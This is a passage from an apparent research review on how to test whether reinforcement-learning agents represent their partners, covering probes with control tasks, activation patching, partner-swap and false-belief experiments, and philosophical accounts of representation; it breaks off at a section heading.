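Finally, the probe itself may learn the task. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that use a language model's activity to label each word in a sentence with its part of speech. They also trained the probes on a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary had a fixed random label. A probe can do this only by recognising the word and memorising its label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

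A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A larger probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so it could have achieved much of its accuracy on the real task by memorising. Cutting its hidden units to ten raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely changed its accuracy on the real task.

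A probe for the partner's position may instead be decoding the self's position and relying on a learned association with where the partner usually is at such moments. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addressed a similar problem in language models. Its probes predicted which internal states would lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. States from early in the model's reasoning led to correct answers more often, so a probe could score well by detecting how early a state came. One of the paper's controls shuffled the real labels among states from the same point in the reasoning. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

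The equivalent here is to shuffle the partner's positions among moments when the self was in the same place. In the corridor, a layer that carries only s gives 90 per cent accuracy on both the real and the shuffled positions. A layer that carries both agents' positions gives 100 per cent on the real positions and 90 per cent on the shuffled ones.

This control also avoids an objection to the original design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb but has only one label in the control task. The paper argues that this makes pure memorisation the best strategy and the task unlike real language. Shuffled partner positions, by contrast, still vary while the self stays in one place.

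### When the partner is out of sight

Hiding the partner behind a wall, as suggested earlier for single units, is also a useful test for probes. The comparison probe should receive the partner's last visible position and velocity, the time since it disappeared, and s. If a probe on the layer predicts the partner's position better than the comparison probe does, the network has kept or computed information beyond these inputs. For instance, suppose the path behind the wall forks, and the partner goes left if it is carrying food and right if it is not. The comparison probe's inputs don't show which branch the partner took, but the probe on the layer can predict it better if the network has stored what the partner was carrying.

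If a probe trained only on moments when the partner is visible is also accurate when the partner is hidden, that is evidence that the network encodes seen and unseen partners in much the same way. If the probe works on hidden moments only after being trained on them, the network still encodes the hidden partner's position, but in a different form.

### Copying a partner position from another run

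Even a well-controlled probe cannot show that the network uses the information the probe decodes. To test whether it does, researchers use activation patching, which copies activity from one run into another.

A grid has three rows and five columns, with a piece of food in each top corner. The self starts in the middle of the bottom row with a wall above it, so it has to step left or right. The partner is in the middle row, on the left or the right, and will reach the food on its own side first. A well-trained agent goes to the side opposite the partner.

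The researcher takes a run with the partner on the left and overwrites the candidate units with their values from another run, the donor. The input and the rest of the layer stay the same, and the later layers compute the agent's move from the mixture. Three donors are useful:

- Donor A has the partner on the right and is otherwise identical. The self went left.
- Donor B has the partner on the left, but both pieces of food are in the left corner. The self went left.
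- Donor C has the partner on the left, but the self is in the bottom right corner, below the food. The self went up.

Without any edit, the agent goes right. The table shows what it should do after each copy.

| What the copied units encode | Donor A | Donor B | Donor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's position, and the network uses it | Left | Right | Right |
| Partner's position, but the network does not use it | Right | Right | Right |
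| Self's position | Right | Right | Up |
| Self's next move | Left | Left | Up |

With donor A alone, we cannot distinguish a signal about the partner from a plan to go left, so we also need donor B. A social representation should give the pattern in the top row, but so would a signal that the network uses only to avoid moving objects.

The two partner positions must require different moves, or even a perfect edit will appear to fail. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), a study of language models trained to play a board game, used 100 pairs of boards that met this condition. The boards in each pair differed only in the location of one opponent piece, and each had a single best move, different from the other's.

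The natural yardstick for the effect is what happens when the partner really moves. If q is the probability that the agent goes left, the edit reproduces a share

(q_edit − q_original) / (q_moved − q_original)

of the real effect. With probabilities of 0.5 after the edit, 0.1 originally and 0.9 when the partner really moves, the share is one half. Other units may still carry the true position, and in a network with memory the next input will show the partner back on the left. The researcher can repeat the copy at every step, or run the test while the partner is out of sight.

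Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, ran a test like this on an agent that looks for cheese in a maze. They found 11 channels, each a small map of the maze, whose activity tracked the cheese's location. Copying in the channels' activity from a maze with the cheese somewhere else changed the agent's most likely move at a key junction in 40 per cent of cases. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, copying changed the move in 11 per cent. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not only, through the cheese's location. The researchers could also redirect the agent by setting channel values by hand, but moving the real cheese worked better, so other parts of the network probably track its location too.

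Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that an effect measured by changing one part of a network may not hold once another part has changed. For example, an agent that waits only when both agents are at the same end of a corridor will wait in response to a copied "partner on the left" signal when it is on the left itself, but not when it is on the right. The researcher should repeat the test with the agent itself in several places. Sometimes the effect changes little. In a circuit in the language model GPT-2 small, changing one component altered another's effect by only 2.6 per cent of its typical size in the median run.

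The length of the test matters too. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a changed action alters the history that later decisions depend on. The first move after an edit gives the cleanest evidence about the signal because the partner has not yet reacted. But only continued play shows whether the edit affects how the two agents interact.

### Edits that work through an unused path

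An edit can produce exactly the predicted behaviour and still mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example with three hidden units, in which p can be a partner's position. The units' activities are p, 0 and p. The network outputs twice the second plus the third, which gives p. The first unit has no outgoing connection and the second is always 0, so only the third carries the position to the output.

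Suppose activity is copied from a run with the partner at 5 into a run with the partner at 1, but only along the direction that raises the first two units equally. The activities change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output changes from 1 to 5. The network responds as if the partner were at 5, although the edit did not change the unit that normally carries the position. The copied difference came from the disconnected unit, and the edit added half of it to the silent unit.

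To detect this, Makelov and colleagues remove the disconnected part of the direction and repeat the edit. In the example, this leaves only the silent unit, which is zero in both runs, so copying it does nothing. They found a similar case in GPT-2 small, in a task where the model chooses between two names. Copying one direction in a layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7 per cent on average, but by only 13.5 per cent without the disconnected part. Copying the whole layer slightly strengthened the preference.

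The risk is greatest when researchers train a direction to produce the effect they want. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) reports that on one benchmark, copying a trained direction typically had two to three times the effect of copying the entire state that contained it. The paper proves that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output the other way. Most of the excess disappeared when the training objective was changed to aim for the natural effect instead of the largest one. Researchers who edit a trained "partner direction" should therefore also report the effect of copying the whole layer.

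Checking that the edited activity looks normal is of limited help. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that common edits often push activity outside its natural range, but that this is harmless if later layers ignore the difference. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models, so they knew which successful edits depended on those pathways. On one task, the edits that did tended to produce activity closer to natural than the other successful edits.

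A better test repeated the edit while keeping each later unit within its range from ordinary runs with the same output, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. This worked well except when every unit stayed in range and only their combination was unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful edits relied on out-of-range activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 per cent on one task for edits using trained directions that were not allowed to overlap with the genuine one. Reliance on out-of-range activity therefore seems rare for simple copying, but not for directions trained to succeed.

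### Plans in a Sokoban agent

The best example to follow for this kind of work on game-playing agents is a study of Sokoban, a single-player puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can get stuck for good after a wrong push. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game from rewards and had no built-in way to look ahead. Each layer of its memory holds 32 numbers for every square of the board.

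The researchers trained linear probes on a square's 32 numbers to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". These probes did far better than probes trained on the raw board.

To test whether the agent used this information, the researchers designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a longer one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels for the agent's own route and 200 for a box's route.

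| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random vector | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vector | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random vectors of similar size often succeeded too, probably because almost any disturbance along the short route can make the agent leave it. Without that comparison, a 30 per cent success rate might have looked like evidence of planning. The trained probes did much better, and the edits changed the agent's behaviour over whole episodes in a specific way that the researchers had predicted. This is strong evidence that the agent uses the plans. A study of partners would need one more control, equivalent to donor B, because a signal about the partner and the agent's own plan can lead to the same move.

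However, using a probe's weights may not be the best way to edit a network. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined a similar Sokoban agent and found individual channels that held its plans. Editing the channels for the agent's own movement made it take a chosen alternative move 53.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20.7 per cent for edits based on a probe. For box movements the rates were close, at 86.3 per cent for channel edits and 82.5 per cent for probe edits.

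In an extreme case, editing along the probe's direction has no effect even though the network uses the signal. Suppose two units have activities p + n and n, where p is the partner's position and n is unrelated noise. A probe can recover p exactly by subtracting the second activity from the first. If the network adds them instead, its output still follows p, with some noise. But an edit along the probe's direction raises the first activity and lowers the second by the same amount, so the sum does not change. Copying both activities from another run would change the output.

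### Reading a partner's intentions

There is less evidence about partners, and most of it comes from probes. Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, trained three agents to cover three landmarks. At first, each agent favoured a particular landmark. In one training run, one agent took the same landmark in 99 per cent of successful episodes, so a probe could predict its choice without using the network's activity. After the researchers shuffled the agents' roles during training, a linear probe on an agent's first hidden layer predicted where another agent would end up 50 to 70 per cent of the time. Chance was 33 per cent, and a probe on the raw input did worse than the one on the hidden layer. But the agents were meant to cover different landmarks, so a probe that detected only the agent's own destination could still be right up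 to 50 per cent of the time.

*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and serve soup. The partners differed in how quickly they did each job. Probes on the agent's memory could not predict these speeds at the start of an episode, but improved as the episode went on. The probes were most accurate for agents that had trained with many partners and could decide which job the partner did. They were much less accurate for agents that could not decide this.

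The study compared its probes with probes trained on random numbers. This comparison does not rule out that a partner's speed is easy to read from the raw history of its moves. The comparison between agents is more informative because all of them could watch their partners. However, an agent that assigns the jobs also influences which of its partner's skills it sees.

The paper suggests starting an agent with the memory from an earlier episode with the same partner, though it did not edit the agents' memory. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) tested a similar idea without a partner. Starting an agent from a saved memory state cut the typical time it took to settle on a solution from about 250 steps to 50, and randomising key dimensions of that state removed the gain. In Overcooked, a memory of the partner's skills should help with the same partner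 and hurt with one whose skills are reversed, while a memory of the kitchen layout would help equally with both.

Other systems represent the partner by design. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), one network learns from labelled examples to output the partner's intentions, such as picking up an onion. In *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht trained an encoder to summarise the partner's observations and actions from the agent's limited view, and fed the summary to the part of the network that chooses actions. A successful probe would be unsurprising in either system. But a separate summary makes the substitution test easy, because a researcher can replace it with the summary from a run with a different partner.

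*Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* (Cao, 2026) applied the Sokoban method to a partner. Two agents start at the bottom of a 9 by 7 grid and go to separate goals at the top, each through one of three narrow corridors. Each observes its own goal but not the other's, and they get a penalty if they collide. Cao trained a probe on one agent's memory to predict which corridor the other would take. The probe's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that weights the three corridors equally, rose from 0.344 at the start, about the level of chance, to 0.903 by the fifth step.

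Cao concludes that the agent tracks its partner's intent, but reports no probe on the raw input. By the fifth step the partner may already have been visible in its corridor, so the probe may have decoded only the partner's position. The probe is less likely to have decoded the agent's own goal, because the agent had that goal from the start, when the probe was still at chance.

Cao then added the probe's weights for a different corridor to the agent's memory during an episode. The probabilities of the agent's next moves shifted slightly, but it did not change course. Only the edits for the right-hand corridor had a larger effect than a random vector, 1.35 times as large. Cao's explanation is that the probe's direction was not the one the agent uses to choose its moves. This fits the Sokoban results for the agent's own movement. But the agent's goal had not changed, so another route may have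 offered little benefit, whatever the agent predicted its partner would do. A better time for the test would be just before both agents reach the same bottleneck.

The method did not carry over to more complex games. When Cao trained two agents on Sokoban levels designed for one player, one solved the puzzle while the other stood in a corner. Cao then used pretrained Overcooked agents, whose networks compress the whole kitchen into 64 numbers with no separate place for each square. Adding a probe's weights for "dish" lowered the team's score by 20 points, but the edit could not specify where the dish was or who was holding it. Cao did not test a random vector for comparison, so general disruption may also have caused the drop.

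Cao also warns that the two agents in the corridor experiment shared one set of weights, so the apparent intent might be a product of the shared network. With shared weights, the partner behaves just as the agent would with the same goal. The agent could then predict its partner from what it has learned about its own routes, and the prediction might fail with a partner trained separately. Sharing weights does not reveal the partner's goal, however, since each agent has its own input and memory, and the probe was at chance at the start.

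## Behaviour when the partner is changed or sees less

Editing a network's activity can show that an agent uses a partner signal, but only in the situations where researchers try the edit. Cao's edits, for example, never involved a partner that had been trained separately. Tests with a changed partner show whether an agent can use partner information outside the situations it trained on. They don't require access to the units, but they can't show which units are responsible.

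| Test | What changes | What researchers measure | Simpler strategy the test can exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner swap | The partner's policy, or way of choosing actions | Score and choices with the new partner | Following a routine that suits only the old partner |
| Change of view | What the partner can see, but not where it is | Whether the agent's choice changes | Reacting only to the partner's position |
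| False belief | The world, while the partner can't see it | Where the agent expects the partner to go | Expecting the partner to act on the true state of the world |

### Partners with unfamiliar policies

Agents that train together often settle on conventions. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) gives the example of one group that learns "always pick green" and another that learns "always pick purple". Each rule works perfectly within its own group without the agents having to watch each other, and fails only when agents from different groups meet.

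Conventions can replace observation completely. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025), in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, trained teams of four agents on a prediction game. At each step, every agent chose an action and guessed what the other three would choose, and the team earned rewards for correct guesses. Normal agents saw the previous actions of two teammates, while "blind" agents received no input. The researchers then replaced two agents in each team with partners that followed fixed cycles of actions.

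| Average score | Sighted, with memory | Sighted, no memory | Blind, with memory | Blind, no memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original team | 9.97 | 9.59 | 8.94 | 9.23 |
| Two partners replaced | 4.80 | 4.04 | 4.57 | 4.62 |

In their original teams, the blind agents scored almost as well as the sighted ones, even though they could not have tracked anyone. After the swap, the sighted agents did no better than the blind ones, so they had probably not learned to use what they saw.

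A low score after a swap means little if no agent could have coordinated with the new partner. To check this, Tessera and colleagues trained new agents with the cycling partners from the start. Each cycle began at a random point, so the agents could not memorise it in advance. Networks with memory learned to predict these partners, memoryless networks did worse and blind ones failed. Such networks can therefore learn to watch their partners, and the first agents failed because their training never required it.

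Matiisen and colleagues replaced a trained agent's two partners in their landmark task with agents that each went straight to a fixed landmark, which left one of the three landmarks free. Teams covered all three landmarks in 55.2 per cent of episodes with the original partners, but in only 31.0 per cent with the replacements.

The average combines very different success rates. In one training run, Matiisen and colleagues found that an agent's team succeeded 78 per cent of the time when the agent's favourite landmark was free, but only 5 or 2 per cent when it had to take one of the others. We would expect this from an agent that heads for its favourite landmark whatever its partners do, which can succeed at most a third of the time on average.

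Shuffling the agents' roles during training greatly reduced the gap between familiar and replacement partners. Teams trained this way succeeded in 43.0 per cent of episodes with familiar partners and 40.4 per cent with replacements, and the results were similar whichever landmark was free. Agents that always chose the same landmark, or chose at random, would not do this well, so these agents must have responded to their partners in some way. They may not have needed to predict their partners' intentions, though, because the replacements went straight to their landmarks. Avoiding the landmarks closest to the replacements would often have been enough.

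### Adapting to a new partner

The usual remedy for conventions is to train an agent with many different partners. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, note that this often fails to make agents reliable with partners they have not seen. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* points out that an agent trained to suit every partner may settle on a static policy that does not fully adapt to any of them. Such an agent could do reasonably well in a swap test without responding to who its partner is. A change in the agent's choices as it gains experience with a partner would be better evidence that it responds to that partner.

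*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* tested a change of partner in the soup-making game Overcooked, where the agent decided which of two jobs its partner did. Halfway through an episode, the researchers replaced a partner that was faster at the first job with one that was faster at the second. The agent moved the new partner mostly to the second job, and soup production recovered. A fixed assignment of jobs could not produce this result, but a simple rule might, such as changing the partner's job whenever soup comes out slowly. Researchers could test for such a rule by slowing down the cooking without changing the partner. An agent that follows the rule would reassign its partner, while one that tracks the partner's abilities should not.

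The same study also trained agents that perceived only their own square, the direction they faced and what they were holding. With unfamiliar partners, these agents averaged 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for similar agents trained with a single partner and 1.08 for agents without memory. An agent can therefore adjust to a partner's competence without seeing where the partner is.

Adapting to new partners and adapting to new surroundings are separate problems. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), two agents had to meet at one of two goals. Agents that had trained with copies of themselves, across many different goal locations, did well with new locations but less well with new partners. When both were new, they scored about half as much as agents that had also trained with varied partners.

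The new partners in this test were trained in much the same way as the old ones, so playing with people was a harder test. In Overcooked, 73 participants played with six types of agent. They scored highest with the agent that had trained on both varied partners and varied kitchens, and rated it the most adaptable. An agent can also get a high joint score by doing most of the work itself, so its individual choices are more informative. In one situation, the agent trained on both put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was well trained, but tended to use another pot if its partner was less trained, so that at least one soup would be finished.

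Zhang and colleagues could decode the partner's level of training from the agent's memory, and their accuracy improved as an episode went on. But they note that the memory captured the partner's broad skill, not its specific intentions. An agent can apparently do well with new partners without a detailed model of what each one is about to do.

### Changing what the partner can see

The second test keeps the partner in the same place but turns it around or blocks its view. A unit that depends only on the partner's position will not change its activity, so it cannot explain a change in the agent's choice.

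Labash, Aru and colleagues (2019), in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, based a test of this kind on an experiment with chimpanzees. A dominant chimpanzee usually takes any food that both animals can reach, but a subordinate one got more when the dominant could not see one of the pieces. In the artificial version, the subordinate agent learned from these rewards:

- 1,000 points for eating food that the dominant agent could not see;
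- minus 1,000 points for eating food that the dominant could see;
- minus 0.1 points for every time step.

Both agents had a 180-degree field of view. The food's position, the dominant's position and the direction the dominant faced all varied, so the subordinate had to combine the three to work out whether the food was safe to take.

Labash and colleagues trained four versions of the subordinate, whose visual input and movements each used either directions relative to its own body or fixed compass directions. The best version, which used body-relative directions for both, took the food in 93.38 per cent of cases where the dominant could not see it and left it alone in 99.3 per cent of cases where the dominant could. An agent that ignored which way the dominant was facing could not have scored this highly on both measures.

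However, the agent may have learned only to avoid food in front of the dominant. There were no obstacles, so avoiding that food was always correct. The dominant also did not act on what it saw, because the reward rule imposed the penalty. Replacing the dominant with an arrow painted on the floor would not change the task.

A harder test would put a wall between the dominant and the food while the dominant still faced the food. An agent that followed the simple rule would stay away, while one that worked out what the dominant could see would take the food. The agent would need earlier experience with walls, but none with walls that block a dominant's view, because it could then learn the answer from rewards.

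Labash and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation. Children and chimpanzees can pass simple perspective tests without training on them, whereas these agents practised the same task for thousands of episodes. The researchers therefore call the agents' ability "level 0" perspective taking, one step below the ability to work out, without such training, what another individual can see.

### Giving the partner a false belief

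In the classic false-belief test for children, a character leaves an object somewhere and someone moves it while the character is away. The child has to say where the character will look for it. A child who answers with the object's true location has not taken the character's outdated belief into account.

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues built an early version of this test for neural networks in *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018). They trained a network to predict other agents' behaviour from observations of them moving around a grid. Each agent had a favourite object but had to visit a star before collecting it. The objects occasionally swapped places when the agent reached the star.

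In the main experiment, the agents could see only two squares in each direction. If a swap happened within view, an agent became much less likely to go back to where it had seen its favourite object. If the swap happened out of view, the agent's next move did not change. The observing network saw every swap, but its predictions followed the same pattern, even for agents not included in its training. The network had therefore learned more than a rule that agents head for an object's true location.

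The result was similar when the network had never seen a swap during training, so it had not simply memorised how agents respond to swaps. But it might have learned that agents ignore distant events, since distance determined what they could see. Its predictions had no sharp boundary, and it expected even swaps out of view to have some effect.

Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained a network on agents with different fields of view. The network estimated from each agent's past behaviour how far away a swap could be and still affect that agent, which rules out its using one fixed distance for all agents. Agents whose view could be blocked by a nearby wall would provide a stricter test.

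The observing network also had an easier task than a real partner because it saw the whole grid and never had to act. The experiment therefore tested prediction but not the use of predictions in an agent's own decisions.

To test an acting agent, researchers could use three boxes and reward the agent for meeting its partner at the box the partner opens. In one version, the partner watches food go into the left box, then goes behind a screen while the food moves to the middle one. An agent that takes the partner's belief into account should go left. In the other version, the partner watches the move, and the agent should go to the middle. The food and both agents must end up in the same places in both versions, so that their current positions cannot explain the difference. Researchers can use the right-hand box to detect an agent that merely treats its partner as ignorant, because such an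 agent has no reason to prefer the left box to the right one.

### When decoding and behaviour disagree

An agent's network can contain the relevant information about a partner even when the agent behaves poorly. In three of their four versions, Labash and colleagues could reliably decode whether the dominant saw the food, but only one version performed well. When they trained networks directly to report whether the dominant could see the food, those with visual input in fixed directions learned faster than those with body-relative input. Yet when the agents had to move and collect the food, the best version had body-relative input. Evidently, the network must also be able to turn information about what another agent can see into the right movements.

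The landmark-navigation study by Matiisen and colleagues seems to show a similar conflict, but its evidence is weaker because the informative probes and the large drop in performance come from different agents. Probes for other agents' destinations were informative only in agents trained with shuffled roles, and those agents coped fairly well with new partners. Performance dropped sharply in agents trained without shuffling, but these agents had fixed favourite landmarks, which made their probe results uninformative.

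A more direct test would be to train a probe on episodes with familiar partners and then apply it to episodes with new ones. If the probe still decodes the new partners' destinations correctly while the agent makes poor choices, the agent has the information but does not use it well. If the probe's accuracy drops sharply, the signal may have depended on the old partners' habits.

The opposite mismatch occurs when agents succeed without tracking anyone, as the blind teams did in the prediction game. Researchers can check for this by training a comparison agent without information about its partner. If it scores just as well, success at the task is not evidence of partner tracking. Tessera and colleagues made a related comparison in Hanabi, a cooperative card game often used to test how agents reason about each other. Networks without memory did almost as well as networks with it, so a high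 score in Hanabi does not show that an agent builds up a model of its partner over time.

The best evidence comes from removing a partner signal while the agent works with unfamiliar partners. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* did this in a cooking game where agents saw only a small area around themselves, using an agent explicitly trained to estimate its partner's location and future actions. In one kitchen, the score was 181.6 when training included neither estimate, 213.2 with only the location estimate, 211.0 with only the action estimate, and 249.0 with both.

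When the researchers blocked the combined signal in the finished agent, its score fell most with the partners that spent the most time out of view. We would expect this if the agent used the signal to keep track of partners it could not see. But partners that were often hidden may also have differed in other ways, so it would be better to hide the same partner for different lengths of time.

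## What counts as one agent modelling another

If an agent does worse without a signal about its partner, it was using that signal. Whether it was also modelling the partner depends on what counts as modelling, and philosophers, psychologists and engineers have set very different standards for that.

A room has food on the left and on the right. The partner eats whatever is on its own side, so the self should go to the other side. One unit in the self's network is on when the partner is on the left and off when it is on the right, and the later layers send the self to the opposite side. Before the self moves, a screen hides the partner, and the unit keeps its last value. On one trial in five, the partner changes sides behind the screen, so the self goes to the same side as the partner and finds the food gone.

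### Information, use and error

It seems natural to say that the unit misrepresented the partner's position on those trials. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) say that a state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the state could misrepresent the property.

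If the partner is on each side equally often, the unit provides 0.28 bits of information about which side the hidden partner is on. Copying the opposite value into the unit, as in the substitution tests, would show whether the network uses this information. It is harder to establish whether the unit can misrepresent the partner's side.

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) divides research on representation into three levels. Some researchers require only that a state carry information, some that the information be useful or in a usable format, and some that the system use it. Information alone doesn't explain how a representation can be wrong. A person wearing glasses that flip the image will reach to the wrong side of an object, even though their visual system carries as much information about the object's location as before.

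The strength of the correlation doesn't show what the unit represents either. The unit carries 1 bit about where the partner was last seen, and only 0.28 bits about where the partner is now. If a unit represented whatever it correlated with best, this one would represent the last sighting and would never be wrong. Shea (2018) rejects that rule in *Representation in Cognitive Science* because a neural representation usually correlates best with other neural representations and with its own immediate causes and effects.

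The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. Feser (2010) explains the idea with a faulty doorbell. Its ringing still means that someone has pressed the button, because its function is to indicate that. People gave the doorbell that function, but Dretske thought that biological needs could also provide functions. His example was a marine bacterium that steers by the Earth's magnetic field and so reaches the low-oxygen water it needs to survive. A bar magnet can send it the wrong way. However, we can describe this either as an error about oxygen or as a correct response to the local magnetic field. The unit poses the same problem, since it is wrong about where the partner is but right about where the partner was last seen.

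Ruth Millikan determines what a signal represents by looking at whatever responds to it, which she calls the consumer. *Teleosemantics* illustrates this with monkeys that run into trees at one alarm call and look up at another. On this account, the first call means "leopard" and the second "eagle", because running into trees helps the monkeys survive when there is a leopard, and looking up helps when there is an eagle. In the room, the consumer is the later layers. When the unit is on, they send the agent right, which succeeds if the partner is on the left now, wherever it was last seen. The unit therefore represents the partner's current side, and it misrepresents that side whenever the partner has crossed behind the screen.

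Training can give the unit this function without biological evolution. Shea counts learning from feedback as a source of functions, alongside natural selection and contributions to an organism's survival. He also stresses that misrepresentation should explain failure. If a rat's hippocampal cells misrepresent its location, the rat sets off in the wrong direction and doesn't reach its food. The self in the room fails to get food for a similar reason.

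However, going right succeeds because the food on the left will be gone, and it would succeed just as well if an experimenter had removed the food. So the unit may represent what happens to the food rather than anything about the partner. Shea's own theory does not depend on identifying a consumer, but the same question arises for it. On that theory, a state represents the condition that directly explains the system's success, without depending on a correlation with some further condition. In the room, the partner's position matters only because of what happens to the food.

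The agent might also use the unit to avoid bumping into the partner in a doorway, and to find the partner when the two must lift something together. The partner's position would then help to explain all three successes, whereas the fate of the food would explain only one. Shea reasons similarly about a brain system that estimates how many things there are. He takes it to represent number in general because it supports comparisons between objects, tones and flashes. A unit that serves several purposes is thus a better candidate for representing the partner's position than one that serves a single purpose. Researchers can find out whether a unit serves several purposes by ablating it in several tasks.

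### How strict the criteria should be

*A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience* (Baker, Lansdell and Kording, 2021) sets out four criteria for neural activity to count as a representation. The activity must correspond to what it represents, help to cause behaviour, play that causal role exclusively, and have a purpose that determines what counts as an error. Penn Today describes the published version of the paper as having three aspects: correlational, causal and teleological (the activity has a purpose).

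The exclusivity criterion is hard for single units to meet. If either of two parallel groups of neurons can drive a behaviour on its own, neither is *the* representation. By this standard, a network with a hundred interchangeable partner-tuned units has at most one representation of the partner, spread over all of them.

On a backward-looking view, a state's purpose is whatever it did in the past that explains why it is there now. On a forward-looking view, its purpose is what it contributes to goals that the system now pursues flexibly. The units of a trained network usually have the same purposes on both views. But if someone set the weights at random and happened to produce a working network, its units would have purposes only on the forward-looking view.

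*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a test for representation can leave out misrepresentation, because neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. Geiger and colleagues keep misrepresentation as a criterion, but point out that we can say a network errs only if we prefer a description that fits it less well. The variable "side where the partner was last seen" describes the network in the room perfectly, and under that description it makes no errors. It errs only if we describe it as tracking where the partner is. They suggest that such a description may still be better if it is simpler, predicts more, or matches what the larger system treats as an error and corrects.

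An experiment would help distinguish a record of the partner's last sighting from a signal about its present position. Suppose the partner has crossed to the right, and the researcher lifts the left half of the screen to reveal an empty floor. The signal about present position should switch off, but the record should stay on because the agent has not seen the partner anywhere else.

The unit might also become more active. O'Keefe and Krupic describe hippocampal "misplace" cells, some of which fire more when an object is missing from its usual place. If the unit behaves like this, its activity at the sight of the empty floor is a correct response to the partner's absence, not a mistake about the partner's position.

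### Whether a rolling ball would do

Suppose the unit responds just as strongly to a ball rolling to the left as to another agent doing so. Some hippocampal cells also respond to moving objects. On a thin view of "social", the unit still counts as a social representation if the network uses it as a signal about another agent. More demanding views require something specific to agents, such as sensitivity to their goals, perceptions or beliefs, or a code that the network uses for both itself and others.

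The best argument for the thin view is that a signal need not represent everything that triggers it. People sometimes see faces in electrical outlets. If a brain area responds to both faces and outlets, and its job is to help us recognise other people, it makes more sense to say that it misrepresents the outlet as a face than that it represents "a face or an outlet", a possibility Baker, Lange and colleagues note. Similarly, if the network learned its task with a partner and never saw a ball, its response to the ball may be a false alarm. The thin view also fits much of social life. Animals that share food or travel in groups need to know where the others are, whether or not they think about one another's minds.

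Defenders of a demanding view can reply that training never made it matter whether the partner was an agent. The partner was the only thing that moved, so "the partner is on the left" and "something moving is on the left" were always true together. If the agent only has to keep out of the way, it should treat the ball and the partner alike, so it isn't making a mistake when it responds to the ball. A network that handles its partner exactly like a ball has learned nothing specific to agents, and calling it "social" would credit it with abilities it lacks.

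Both arguments depend on what the response to the ball leads to. An agent that gives up the food on the left because of a ball loses a meal the ball would not have eaten, whereas an agent that steps aside for a ball in a doorway loses nothing. The same activity could therefore be a false alarm in the food task and correct in the doorway.

It may also be better to judge several units together than the tuning of one. In Shea's simplified version of the number system, one component registers how many things there are and another registers what kind they are. A network could similarly have one unit for where something is and another for whether it is a partner or a ball. The position unit would respond equally to partners and balls, but later layers could combine the two signals so that the agent waits for a partner to move aside and walks around a ball. It seems best to call the combination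 social, together with how the network uses it. A researcher can test for this by leaving the position unit alone, switching the other unit from "partner" to "ball" and checking whether the agent stops waiting.

A position unit cannot meet the demanding standards alone, because its activity is the same whether the partner wants food or water, and whether the partner is looking at the self or has its eyes shut. It could still provide one of the inputs the network needs to predict what the partner will do.

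A shared code for self and other is weaker evidence that one agent is modelling another than it may seem. A radar screen shows every aircraft with the same kind of dot, whether or not it has a pilot. Mirror neurons respond to both an animal's own actions and another's, but Shea notes that researchers dispute whether they represent the other's goals or just patterns of action. A shared code is more interesting if the agent can use it to apply what it has learned about itself to its partner. Experiments on animals have tested for this ability.

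### Reading minds or reading behaviour

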